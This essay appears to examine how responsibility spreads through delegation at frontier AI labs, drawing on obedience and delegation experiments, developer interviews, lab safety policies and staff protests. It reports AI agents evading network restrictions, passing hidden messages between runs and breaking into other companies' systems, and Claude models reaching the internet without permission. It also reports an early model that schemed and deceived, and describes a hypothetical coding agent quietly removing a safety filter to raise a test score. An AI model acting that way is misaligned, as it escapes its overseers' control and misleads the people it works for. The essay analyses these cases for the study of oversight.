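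Another version is closer to the position of an engineer who works on a model but doesn't release it. The volunteer still read out the word pairs, but a second "teacher", who secretly worked for Milgram, pressed the switches. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 stayed to the end. Milgram reports in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that they said the man at the switch was responsible. He thought modern society was full of such situations, and that people find it easy to ignore responsibility when each is "only an intermediate link in a chain of evil action".

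Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his records at Yale. Their counts include these:

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Volunteer reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
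| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves the volunteer to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Unlike in the baseline, the volunteer in the side-task version didn't press the switch and had a companion who pressed it willingly. Having a companion probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since only 29 people went to the end in a version where two companions urged them on but they had to press the switch themselves. With 40 people in each version, though, chance could explain some of the difference.

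The result with two refusing colleagues offers some hope that dissent will spread, but one refusal may not be enough. In a later replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, which Econlib (2017) quotes, seeing one other person refuse had no apparent effect. People may dismiss a single refusal as a personal quirk but begin to see refusing as normal when a second person does it. Burger stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so he could not observe people who would have refused later.

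Some volunteers talked about responsibility while deciding whether to continue. In Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, an unemployed man he calls Fred Prozi feared that something had happened to the learner and asked the experimenter to check. The experimenter refused. Prozi asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, and when he said yes, Prozi continued to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, said she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the learner, and stopped at 210 volts.

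Prozi left the judgement to a man who had just declined to find out the facts. An engineer would make the same mistake if she felt reassured by a safety team that had refused to run the relevant test.

### Did the volunteers believe in the shocks?

Gina Perry, who helped to compile the archive counts, has questioned what they mean. Using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, she and three colleagues report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2020) that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), an earlier study of 91 recorded conversations found that most obedient volunteers justified continuing by saying the learner wasn't really being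 harmed. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going.

These findings weaken Milgram's claim that most ordinary people will torture a stranger on request. But someone who has just gone to 450 volts despite a man's screams has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. Doubt also doesn't easily explain Prozi's distress. And disbelief would have to vary enormously between versions of the experiment to explain why 37 people went to the end in one and 4 in another. The differences between versions are therefore better evidence than the 62.5% obedience rate in the baseline.

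The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who worked with Perry) and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers cooperated because they believed in the project. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they describe a study in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. The men did not conform automatically to their roles, and acted as members of their group only to the extent that they identified with it. *Engaged followership and toxic science* applies the same idea to Milgram's experiments, citing interviews in which 11 of 46 volunteers said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important.

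If this is right, enthusiasm may be more dangerous than obedience at a frontier lab. A builder who joined because she thinks AI will cure diseases may assume that a company with such good aims has already weighed the harm.

The evidence for this reading is mixed. *Shock Treatment* reports that obedience was higher in the versions where outside observers thought a volunteer would identify with the experimenter, but notes that these estimates were made long afterwards, because Milgram never measured identification. Obedience fell to 19 of 40 volunteers when he moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, as the theory predicts. But Nick Haslam and his colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after allowing for other differences between versions.

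In a recent replication in Poland, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tested whether people obey less if they have first helped the learner. They used a shortened procedure that ended at 150 volts. Half of their 80 volunteers spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him. Of these 40, 31 pressed every switch, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), although those who had taught the learner needed significantly more prompts from the experimenter. Obedience up to 150 volts is evidently still common, but the study doesn't establish that a little personal involvement reduces it.

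Grzyb and Dolinski also discuss how Milgram's volunteers divided responsibility between the experimenter, the learner and themselves when asked. Those who had refused to continue assigned most of it to themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Milgram wrote of the "disappearance of a sense of responsibility", which seems too strong, though people may have felt less responsible while giving the shocks than they did afterwards.

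### Acting through someone else

Economists have studied delegation using real money and simpler choices. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who shared the least, so they did not need to tell anyone to be selfish.

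This design makes it hard to separate the effect of feeling less guilty from the effect of choosing stingy agents. But choosing agents this way is worrying in itself. A lab that replaced each cautious safety lead with a more accommodating one could lower its standards without ordering anyone to do so.

Delegation does not always reduce generosity. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to delegate the decision, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the people who most wanted the money were also the least willing to give up control over it.

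In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied how others treat someone who delegates. In their main version, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four, and each group had 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone five points, or give himself and the second player nine each and the other two one each. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then pay a point to take up to seven points from other players.

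On average, the punishers took 4.27 points from a first player who imposed the unfair split himself. If he delegated and the second player imposed it, he lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seemed to expect this, since 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish and 56% did when punishment was possible. In a ten-round version, the punishers never learned to blame the delegator more, and delegation became more common.

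The threat of punishment made people answerable for their choices, and it improved conduct even though many used delegation to avoid blame. It raised the proportion of fair choices from 35% to 63% when first players could not delegate, and the proportion of groups that ended with the fair split from 20% to 61% when they could.

In this game, delegation had no legitimate purpose, since the second player knew nothing the first didn't. A safety team usually knows more than an engineer about how people misuse models, so the engineer may have a good reason to rely on it. The experiment is a better warning about the company as a whole. If a release goes badly, outsiders may blame the safety team that approved it and overlook the executives who gave the team three days to test the model.

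### When nobody feels decisive

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, asked 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, to choose between €10 and the life of a mouse. Those who took the money knew that the experimenters would gas the mouse, and had watched a video of the process. Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without talking. If one or more members took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

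A person who cares only about results has a reason to behave differently in the group. Suppose she would give up to €50 to save eight mice. She would turn down the €10 if she were deciding alone. In the group, her refusal saves the mice only if all seven others also refuse. If she thinks the chance of that is 10%, refusing is worth €5 to her, so she takes the money. In general, she takes it if the value she puts on the mice, multiplied by the chance that all the others refuse, is no more than €10.

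A participant's chance of being decisive falls quickly as the group grows. In a group of eight, if each of the other seven took the money as often as people did alone, the chance that they all refused would be 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. She would then refuse only if she valued the eight mice at more than about €750. In the experiment, people who thought themselves less likely to be decisive took the money more often, but about 18% of those who were certain they could not save the mice still turned it down.

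The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Comparing one mouse with eight also complicates the result, although it probably makes the group effect look smaller than it was. The experimenters got a similar result when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. People in groups became more selfish the second time they played. When they decided in turn, almost nobody chose the donation after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

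In the Bonn experiment, as in the unilateralist's curse, one person's choice is enough to bring about the outcome. This fits competing labs better than colleagues within a lab. An engineer who stays silent because a rival will build the model anyway reasons like the Bonn volunteers. Inside her own company, a single warning may be enough to prompt a test, so her choice is far more likely to be decisive there.

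### Vague instructions to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who hand a task to a machine. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple computer program. A second study, with 801 people, let them choose whether to delegate and got nearly the same results:

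| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program exactly what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without spelling out a lie. But part of the drop in honesty may come from how the researchers counted it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. The main findings still held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports.

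Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the die task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. The vagueness of the instructions therefore seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. A manager who tells an engineer to "get the score up" may be giving a similarly vague instruction.

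Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Newer models have long since replaced the four tested, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models behave.

The human side of the result matters more now that AI writes most of the leading labs' code. Suppose the engineer in the running example asks a coding agent to raise her model's score on a programming test by Friday. The agent might remove a filter that kept material about computer attacks out of the training data, because doing so raises the score. A junior colleague might have asked first whether she wanted the filter removed. She never asked for that change, and if she reads only the score, she may never find out about it.

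She can reduce this risk by telling the agent what it must not change. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective. She would still have to think of the danger before she could forbid it, so using an agent does not relieve her of that part of the judgement.

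Other experiments with machines have found no harm, or even a benefit. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where the whole group can lose if its members contribute too little. This may be because the delegators would have shared the loss, whereas in the die game they profited from every lie. People also do not always hold delegation to a machine against the person who chose it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), they were about as generous to someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as to someone whose decision had been given to the model at random.

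### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

Experiments can test whether delegating a decision makes people feel less responsible and whether others blame them less, but not whether they are less responsible. That depends on what they owed to others before they delegated, which an experiment can't measure.

Another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment shows how far blame and responsibility can differ. The first player could leave the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of imposing the unfair split. When it did, the punishers took an average of 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose the split himself. Leaving the decision to the die spared him some of the blame, even though a die has no facts or judgement.

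An engineer may likewise feel relieved to hear that another team will decide, even if that team doesn't meet the conditions for delegation. Her relief is therefore poor evidence that she has delegated properly.

The volunteers in the mouse experiment probably would not have saved any mice by refusing. The experiment cannot show whether that excuses them, because this is a moral question, like the one Parfit raises with his two shooters.

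### From students to specialists

Most of these volunteers were students or members of the public, dealing with strangers for an hour or so. In the die game they could earn at most 60 cents, while an engineer at a frontier lab may own shares worth millions of dollars. That much money gives her a stronger motive to ignore the consequences of her work, but she also has more reason to consider them, because the possible harm is far greater than the gassing of a mouse. The experiments do not show which would influence her more.

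In some ways she is better placed than the volunteers, because she has weeks to think, can consult colleagues she will still be working with next year, and knows much more about her work than Prozi knew about electric shocks. But the people at risk are strangers she will never meet, and Milgram's volunteers were much more willing to hurt strangers than friends or relatives. Experience may not help her, since people delegated more as they learned Bartling and Fischbacher's game and became more selfish when they repeated the charity experiment in groups.

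Highly paid people do use the same excuses. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped conceal huge losses at the energy company Enron and later went to prison. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". This is a single example, given after his conviction, so it cannot show how common such reasoning is among specialists.

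The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that delegation can weaken people's sense of responsibility, but they don't provide a way to estimate the size of the effect at a frontier lab. Interviews with AI developers give evidence from closer to that setting, but they are worse at isolating causes. A lab could get better evidence by running an experiment on itself. For a random half of its training changes, it could name one engineer who must tell the safety team what new abilities to expect, and it could keep its usual procedure for the rest. People who did not know which changes had a named engineer could then judge whether the safety team had received the warnings it needed.

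## How AI firms divide the work of judging consequences

Interviews with people who build AI for a living reflect the engineer's situation better than an experiment with mice does, although they record only what people are willing to say. Most of the detailed interviews date from around 2022, before or just as ChatGPT appeared, so they describe an earlier and much less wealthy industry.

### What developers say

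Tricia Griffin, who catalogued developers' excuses, interviewed 40 of them between February and October 2022. They worked in many countries and industries. She found most of them on LinkedIn, promised anonymity and asked them not to discuss particular employers. One question was whether they could pause a project, or take part of a system out of use, while somebody looked into a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. (Three did not get the question.)

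She also asked the developers what people in their position should be able to do. Sixteen thought they should have the power to stop the work, and 18 thought they should be able to raise the problem but leave the decision to someone else. Many thought it depended on seniority, and that a junior developer should report a danger while the person who built the model should act on it. Few wanted to hand over the judgement completely, and only one rejected the power to stop the work without asking for a right to raise the alarm instead.

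The same developers did not always notice when they were making moral judgements. One described often deciding alone which data to keep, which model to use and what the system's goal should be. Seventeen of the 40 called their occupation neither ethical nor unethical, in some cases because nobody in it had considered the question. Griffin told Maastricht University that when developers present models at conferences, their colleagues examine only the technical side.

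For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their team. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a person working on one part can ignore the details of the rest. They argue that engineers come to treat the people affected by a system as details that belong to another module.

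One of the 27, much like the engineer who improves a training method, had developed a general procedure for making models more accurate and liked that its uses were potentially endless. He saw no danger in it beyond the abuse possible with any machine learning. Another engineer compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and cannot help it if a customer makes gun barrels. A third, who worked on machine translation, left the problem of bias to whichever client deployed the system. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

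The pipe-maker has a point, since he may never learn who bought the pipe. But a frontier lab does most of the work itself, from the training method to the finished product. The engineer can find out who will test the next model and message them. Modularity explains why she might not think to do so, but it is a weaker excuse for her than for someone who publishes free software.

### Raising a concern and getting it resolved

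Engineers who notice a problem often cannot get it fixed. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in mid-2022 about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The outcome depended heavily on how much of the employer's business the concern called into question. When one engineer found an error in a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated at once. The same engineer later objected to a way of rounding map coordinates that would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "check further", for properties on the boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

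Others deliberately did a poor job of building what they had been assigned, moved to another project, or resigned. A few got results. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager he would not help rush out an update that might endanger patients, and the company reconsidered. Money and immigration status affected who could take such risks. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country soon after losing it.

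Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern to report, so their results cannot show how common such concerns are, and many of the projects had nothing to do with AI. Their finding about scope is still worrying for frontier labs. An engineer who reports a bug in a safety test is helping the lab do what it already wants to do, while one who says the lab should not make its next model more capable is objecting to the lab's main purpose.

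Builders at frontier labs may have more bargaining power than most of those engineers. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that so few people can advance the most capable models that a lab cannot risk losing them. He concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. A lab can ignore one unhappy researcher more easily than fifty. The venture capitalist's evidence is mainly his own experience and conversations with lab staff.

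More recent figures suggest that regret is common among developers in general. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that researchers in Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 developers and found that more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The article also reports that most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position, though people do not always behave as they predict.

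The habit of leaving consequences to others may begin before a first job. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American institutions. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she reported that their concern for public welfare declined during their degrees and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. The students also thought their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues less than technical skills, and Cech linked this to their loss of interest. Her survey fits Wasserstrom's suspicion that a role narrows what people notice, but students change in many ways between 18 and 22, and she did not assign them to programmes at random, so their training may not have caused the decline. Her findings are also more than a decade old, and many AI builders studied mathematics or physics rather than engineering.

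There is little direct evidence about frontier lab staff. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with research scientists, including at least seven then working at frontier companies and four who had left. The interviews covered deployment decisions but focused on whether AI will automate AI research. The whistleblower group AIWI has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey of employees at six frontier labs about what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has said it will publish a report. Until someone publishes such results, nobody outside the labs can say what share of builders rely on their safety teams, or whether those who do have checked what the teams know.

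### Ethics staff without authority

An engineer with a question about the consequences of her work can take it to her company's ethics staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They had approached more than 150, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those interviewed said that colleagues were usually friendly and often keen to help. But the ethics staff could not require a product team to change anything before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money that a change would take.

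Teams often came to ethics workers late, after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection would mean missing a deadline. Some ethics workers avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and said they were there to help make a better product. One worker who wanted a platform to slow the spread of harmful material had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, which he never managed to prove.

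The interviewers also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed, so fairness problems rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Frequent reorganisations made things worse. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Each reorganisation also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of formal power. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem near a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it.

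These ethics teams were assigned to judge consequences, but they often lacked the facts and almost always lacked the power to stop anything. An engineer who relied on them was in practice relying on one colleague's charm and persistence. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a later review of the research, lists lack of power to act among four common barriers, along with modularity, the belief that technology is neutral, and company culture.

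The teams Ali and colleagues studied mostly dealt with bias and fairness in ordinary products. Frontier labs have since written formal procedures for catastrophic risks, with named decision-makers, so their safety staff may be in a stronger position than those teams were.

### Who can stop a model at three labs

Labs have promised to follow those procedures, but outsiders can seldom check whether they do. The procedures still show whom each lab has put in charge of judging consequences.

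At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which makes the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for "making all final decisions", including whether to deploy a model and which remaining risks to accept. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members. The evaluators gave the company 75% for the clarity of its decision procedure but nothing for a risk committee at management level, because the framework mentions none.

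The board's Safety and Security Committee, which the computer scientist Zico Kolter has chaired since September 2024, can delay a release until OpenAI deals with its concerns. On paper, the committee is the strongest check at OpenAI because it does not answer to the chief executive. But its members are part-time directors who depend largely on the company for information. The framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that this would not greatly increase the overall risk.

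Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff tested a model and reported on its capabilities, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough for training or release to continue. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. As one of the two decision-makers, the responsible scaling officer could block a model, which OpenAI's advisory group could not. But from October 2024 the post belonged to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He had the facts because he led much of the research, but he was judging work for which he was partly responsible and from which he stood to gain.

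In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew an earlier promise to stop training whenever its own safeguards fell short. It argued that a lab that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk, some with outside review. An engineer who had joined Anthropic because of the old promise would have had to reconsider what she was relying on.

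Google DeepMind spreads the decision more widely. Its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says that when a model reaches a worrying level of ability, one or more internal councils will review and approve the company's response. Senior executives lead the councils, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, heads the one for the most advanced systems. The framework does not make clear which council makes the final decision, or whether Google's top management can overrule it. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that sharing responsibility like this can leave nobody answerable, which is known as the problem of many hands.

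All three labs publish test results with their major models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the California and EU rules that now require some of this reporting. Outsiders learn which tests a lab ran and what it concluded, but rarely whether anyone on the safety staff disagreed. The reports can also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental.

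The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested one of these systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a report by a United Nations scientific panel. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between supposedly separate runs, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

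For two months, the people who might have stopped the tests did not know what some engineers had already seen. The four conditions for delegation can fail this way even when nobody hides anything. Another reported case is harder to excuse. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, while executives were pressing for faster testing.

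Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations without permission. The company already had the transcripts but ran this search only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has broken up several teams that its builders might have relied on. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days, and its remaining members joined other research groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

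In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. A Mission Alignment team, created that September to explain and promote the company's mission, lasted until February 2026. OpenAI made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and moved the other members elsewhere.

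OpenAI kept its Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, but moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024 and was advertising for a new one at the end of 2025. The company has defended such changes as a way of bringing safety work closer to the people who build the models. Microsoft gave a similar explanation when it laid off one of its AI ethics teams, as *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts. Microsoft said it had moved individual ethics workers into its product groups.

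This defence has some merit. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers will hear about choices that a separate team would miss, which is Heather Douglas's main worry about oversight from outside. But the researcher will also report to a manager whose success depends on shipping the product, and a team with its own leader and budget can object in a way that six scattered people cannot. Reorganisation also creates a practical problem for builders, because an engineer who warned a colleague on a team about her training method in April may find in June that the team no longer exists and nobody has taken up her warning.

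### Raising a concern inside a lab

If the safety team ignores her or no longer exists, she needs another way to reach someone with authority. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies listed channels including legal and human resources departments, board members and outside parties. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the complaint was about him.

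The quality of AI companies' internal whistleblowing systems varies widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies of eight companies. Three got full marks for explicitly protecting people who report breaches of the company's safety framework or other safety commitments, and the other five got none. No company had an independent body certify that its system worked, and none got any credit for training its staff to use it. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven labs, also found wide differences in what staff could report, how well the company protected them and how independent the reviewers were.

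Even a good whistleblowing policy does little for employees who don't know about it or don't trust it. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, campaigners describe interviews with current and former lab employees, many of whom did not understand their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected that using it would bring subtle penalties rather than dismissal. The interviews are weak evidence of how widespread the distrust is, because the campaigners want companies to publish their policies and do not say how many people they interviewed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal channels.

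Some staff bypass internal reporting channels. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. It cannot count the concerns that managers quietly resolved, so these cases do not show that internal reporting usually fails.

### Auditors and government testers

An outside auditor could supply some of the independence that a company's own staff lack. In September 2026, SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety, and they have since agreed deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January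 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Each company will choose its own auditor. This need not make the auditors useless, since companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. But financial auditors work to outside standards, and can lose their licences or be sued for approving false accounts. AI auditors do not yet have many such standards or face much risk of such penalties.

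Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also committed his company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Such access would help with the second condition, because evaluators could see a training method before it was used in a finished model. It would not help with the third because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, an outsider at most labs can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

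Government testers are not paid by the labs, but they can still face pressure. The US Commerce Department tests advanced models at what is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China may not welcome bad news about their models. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result, but it gives builders a reason to ask who sees the results first.

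### When safety advice has changed a release

Labs sometimes delay releases for safety work. OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, testing and revision before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone could download, and Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. Its researchers then trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, and OpenAI released the model in August. The group was responsible for judging the risk, had the information it needed, and finished its review before the release, which nobody could have reversed.

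Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to use an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo had no power to enforce this advice. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it in May 2025, and added stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Perhaps Anthropic would have fixed the early version anyway, since labs seldom release unfinished models. OpenAI's decision to pause its largest planned training run in 2026 is a more expensive example, but it came after the agents had broken out.

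Companies have also gone ahead too soon. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's testers had about a week to assess GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

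Nobody can work out a success rate from these stories. Companies tend to announce delays that make them look responsible, former employees are more likely to talk about failures, and a private conversation that leads an engineer to drop a risky idea leaves no public record. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a better measure, in which a lab could publish how many decisions it recorded, how many someone challenged, and how many changed as a result. They think the last number would be more informative than a count of the models a lab had stopped.

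Without such figures, one can only compare the arrangements on paper with the four conditions for delegation:

| Who judges | Has the task | Has the facts | Can stop the work | Is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Partly, from reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, it advises the leadership | No, the leadership appoints it |
| OpenAI's board committee | Yes, as overseer | Unknown, depends on what the company tells it | Yes for releases, unknown for training | Largely |
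| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the chief executive | No, a co-founder held the post |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Yes, as overseers | Unknown | Probably, through control of management | Partly, trust members own no shares |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes | Unknown | Unknown whether Google can overrule them | No, executives lead them |
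| Auditors under the White House accord | Partly, details unsettled | Unknown | No such power announced | Unknown, the company hires them |
| US government testers | Partly | Depends on the access a lab gives | No | In doubt |

The people who know most about the models tend to be the least independent, as Thompson expected of his overseers. Anthropic's officer knew the research because he helped lead it, while OpenAI's board committee is free to object but may not hear of a problem in time. A lab could narrow this gap between knowledge and independence by letting safety staff take a disagreement to the board committee without asking the chief executive first.

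Several of these facts are unknown only to outsiders. An engineer at one of these labs can ask whether the safety team reads proposals for new training methods, how many days it had to test the last model, and what happened the last time it objected. If her manager cannot tell her, the people who approve her work may not know either.

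## Refusals, resignations and open letters at AI firms

An engineer who asks those questions and dislikes the answers can object. AI staff have signed petitions, refused tasks and resigned, and the reasons they gave show what they think they owe to people outside the company. The effects of these protests are harder to judge, because companies rarely admit that staff objections changed a decision, and other pressures often favor the same change.

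Public cases are also a biased sample, since quiet successes and departures seldom make the news. People who have just quit may exaggerate, and companies often stay silent about personnel matters for legal reasons. Public cases can therefore show that a form of protest has worked, or that someone lost a job over it, but not how often either happens.

### Refusing military work

In 2017 Google took a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review.

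On 1 June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later the company published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. The signers made up less than 5% of the workforce and got most of what they had asked for.

Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Their refusal led Google to postpone the work.

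None of this stopped Maven, because the Pentagon turned to other contractors, including Palantir. But the signers had asked their own employer to stay out of the project, and for a while Google did. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

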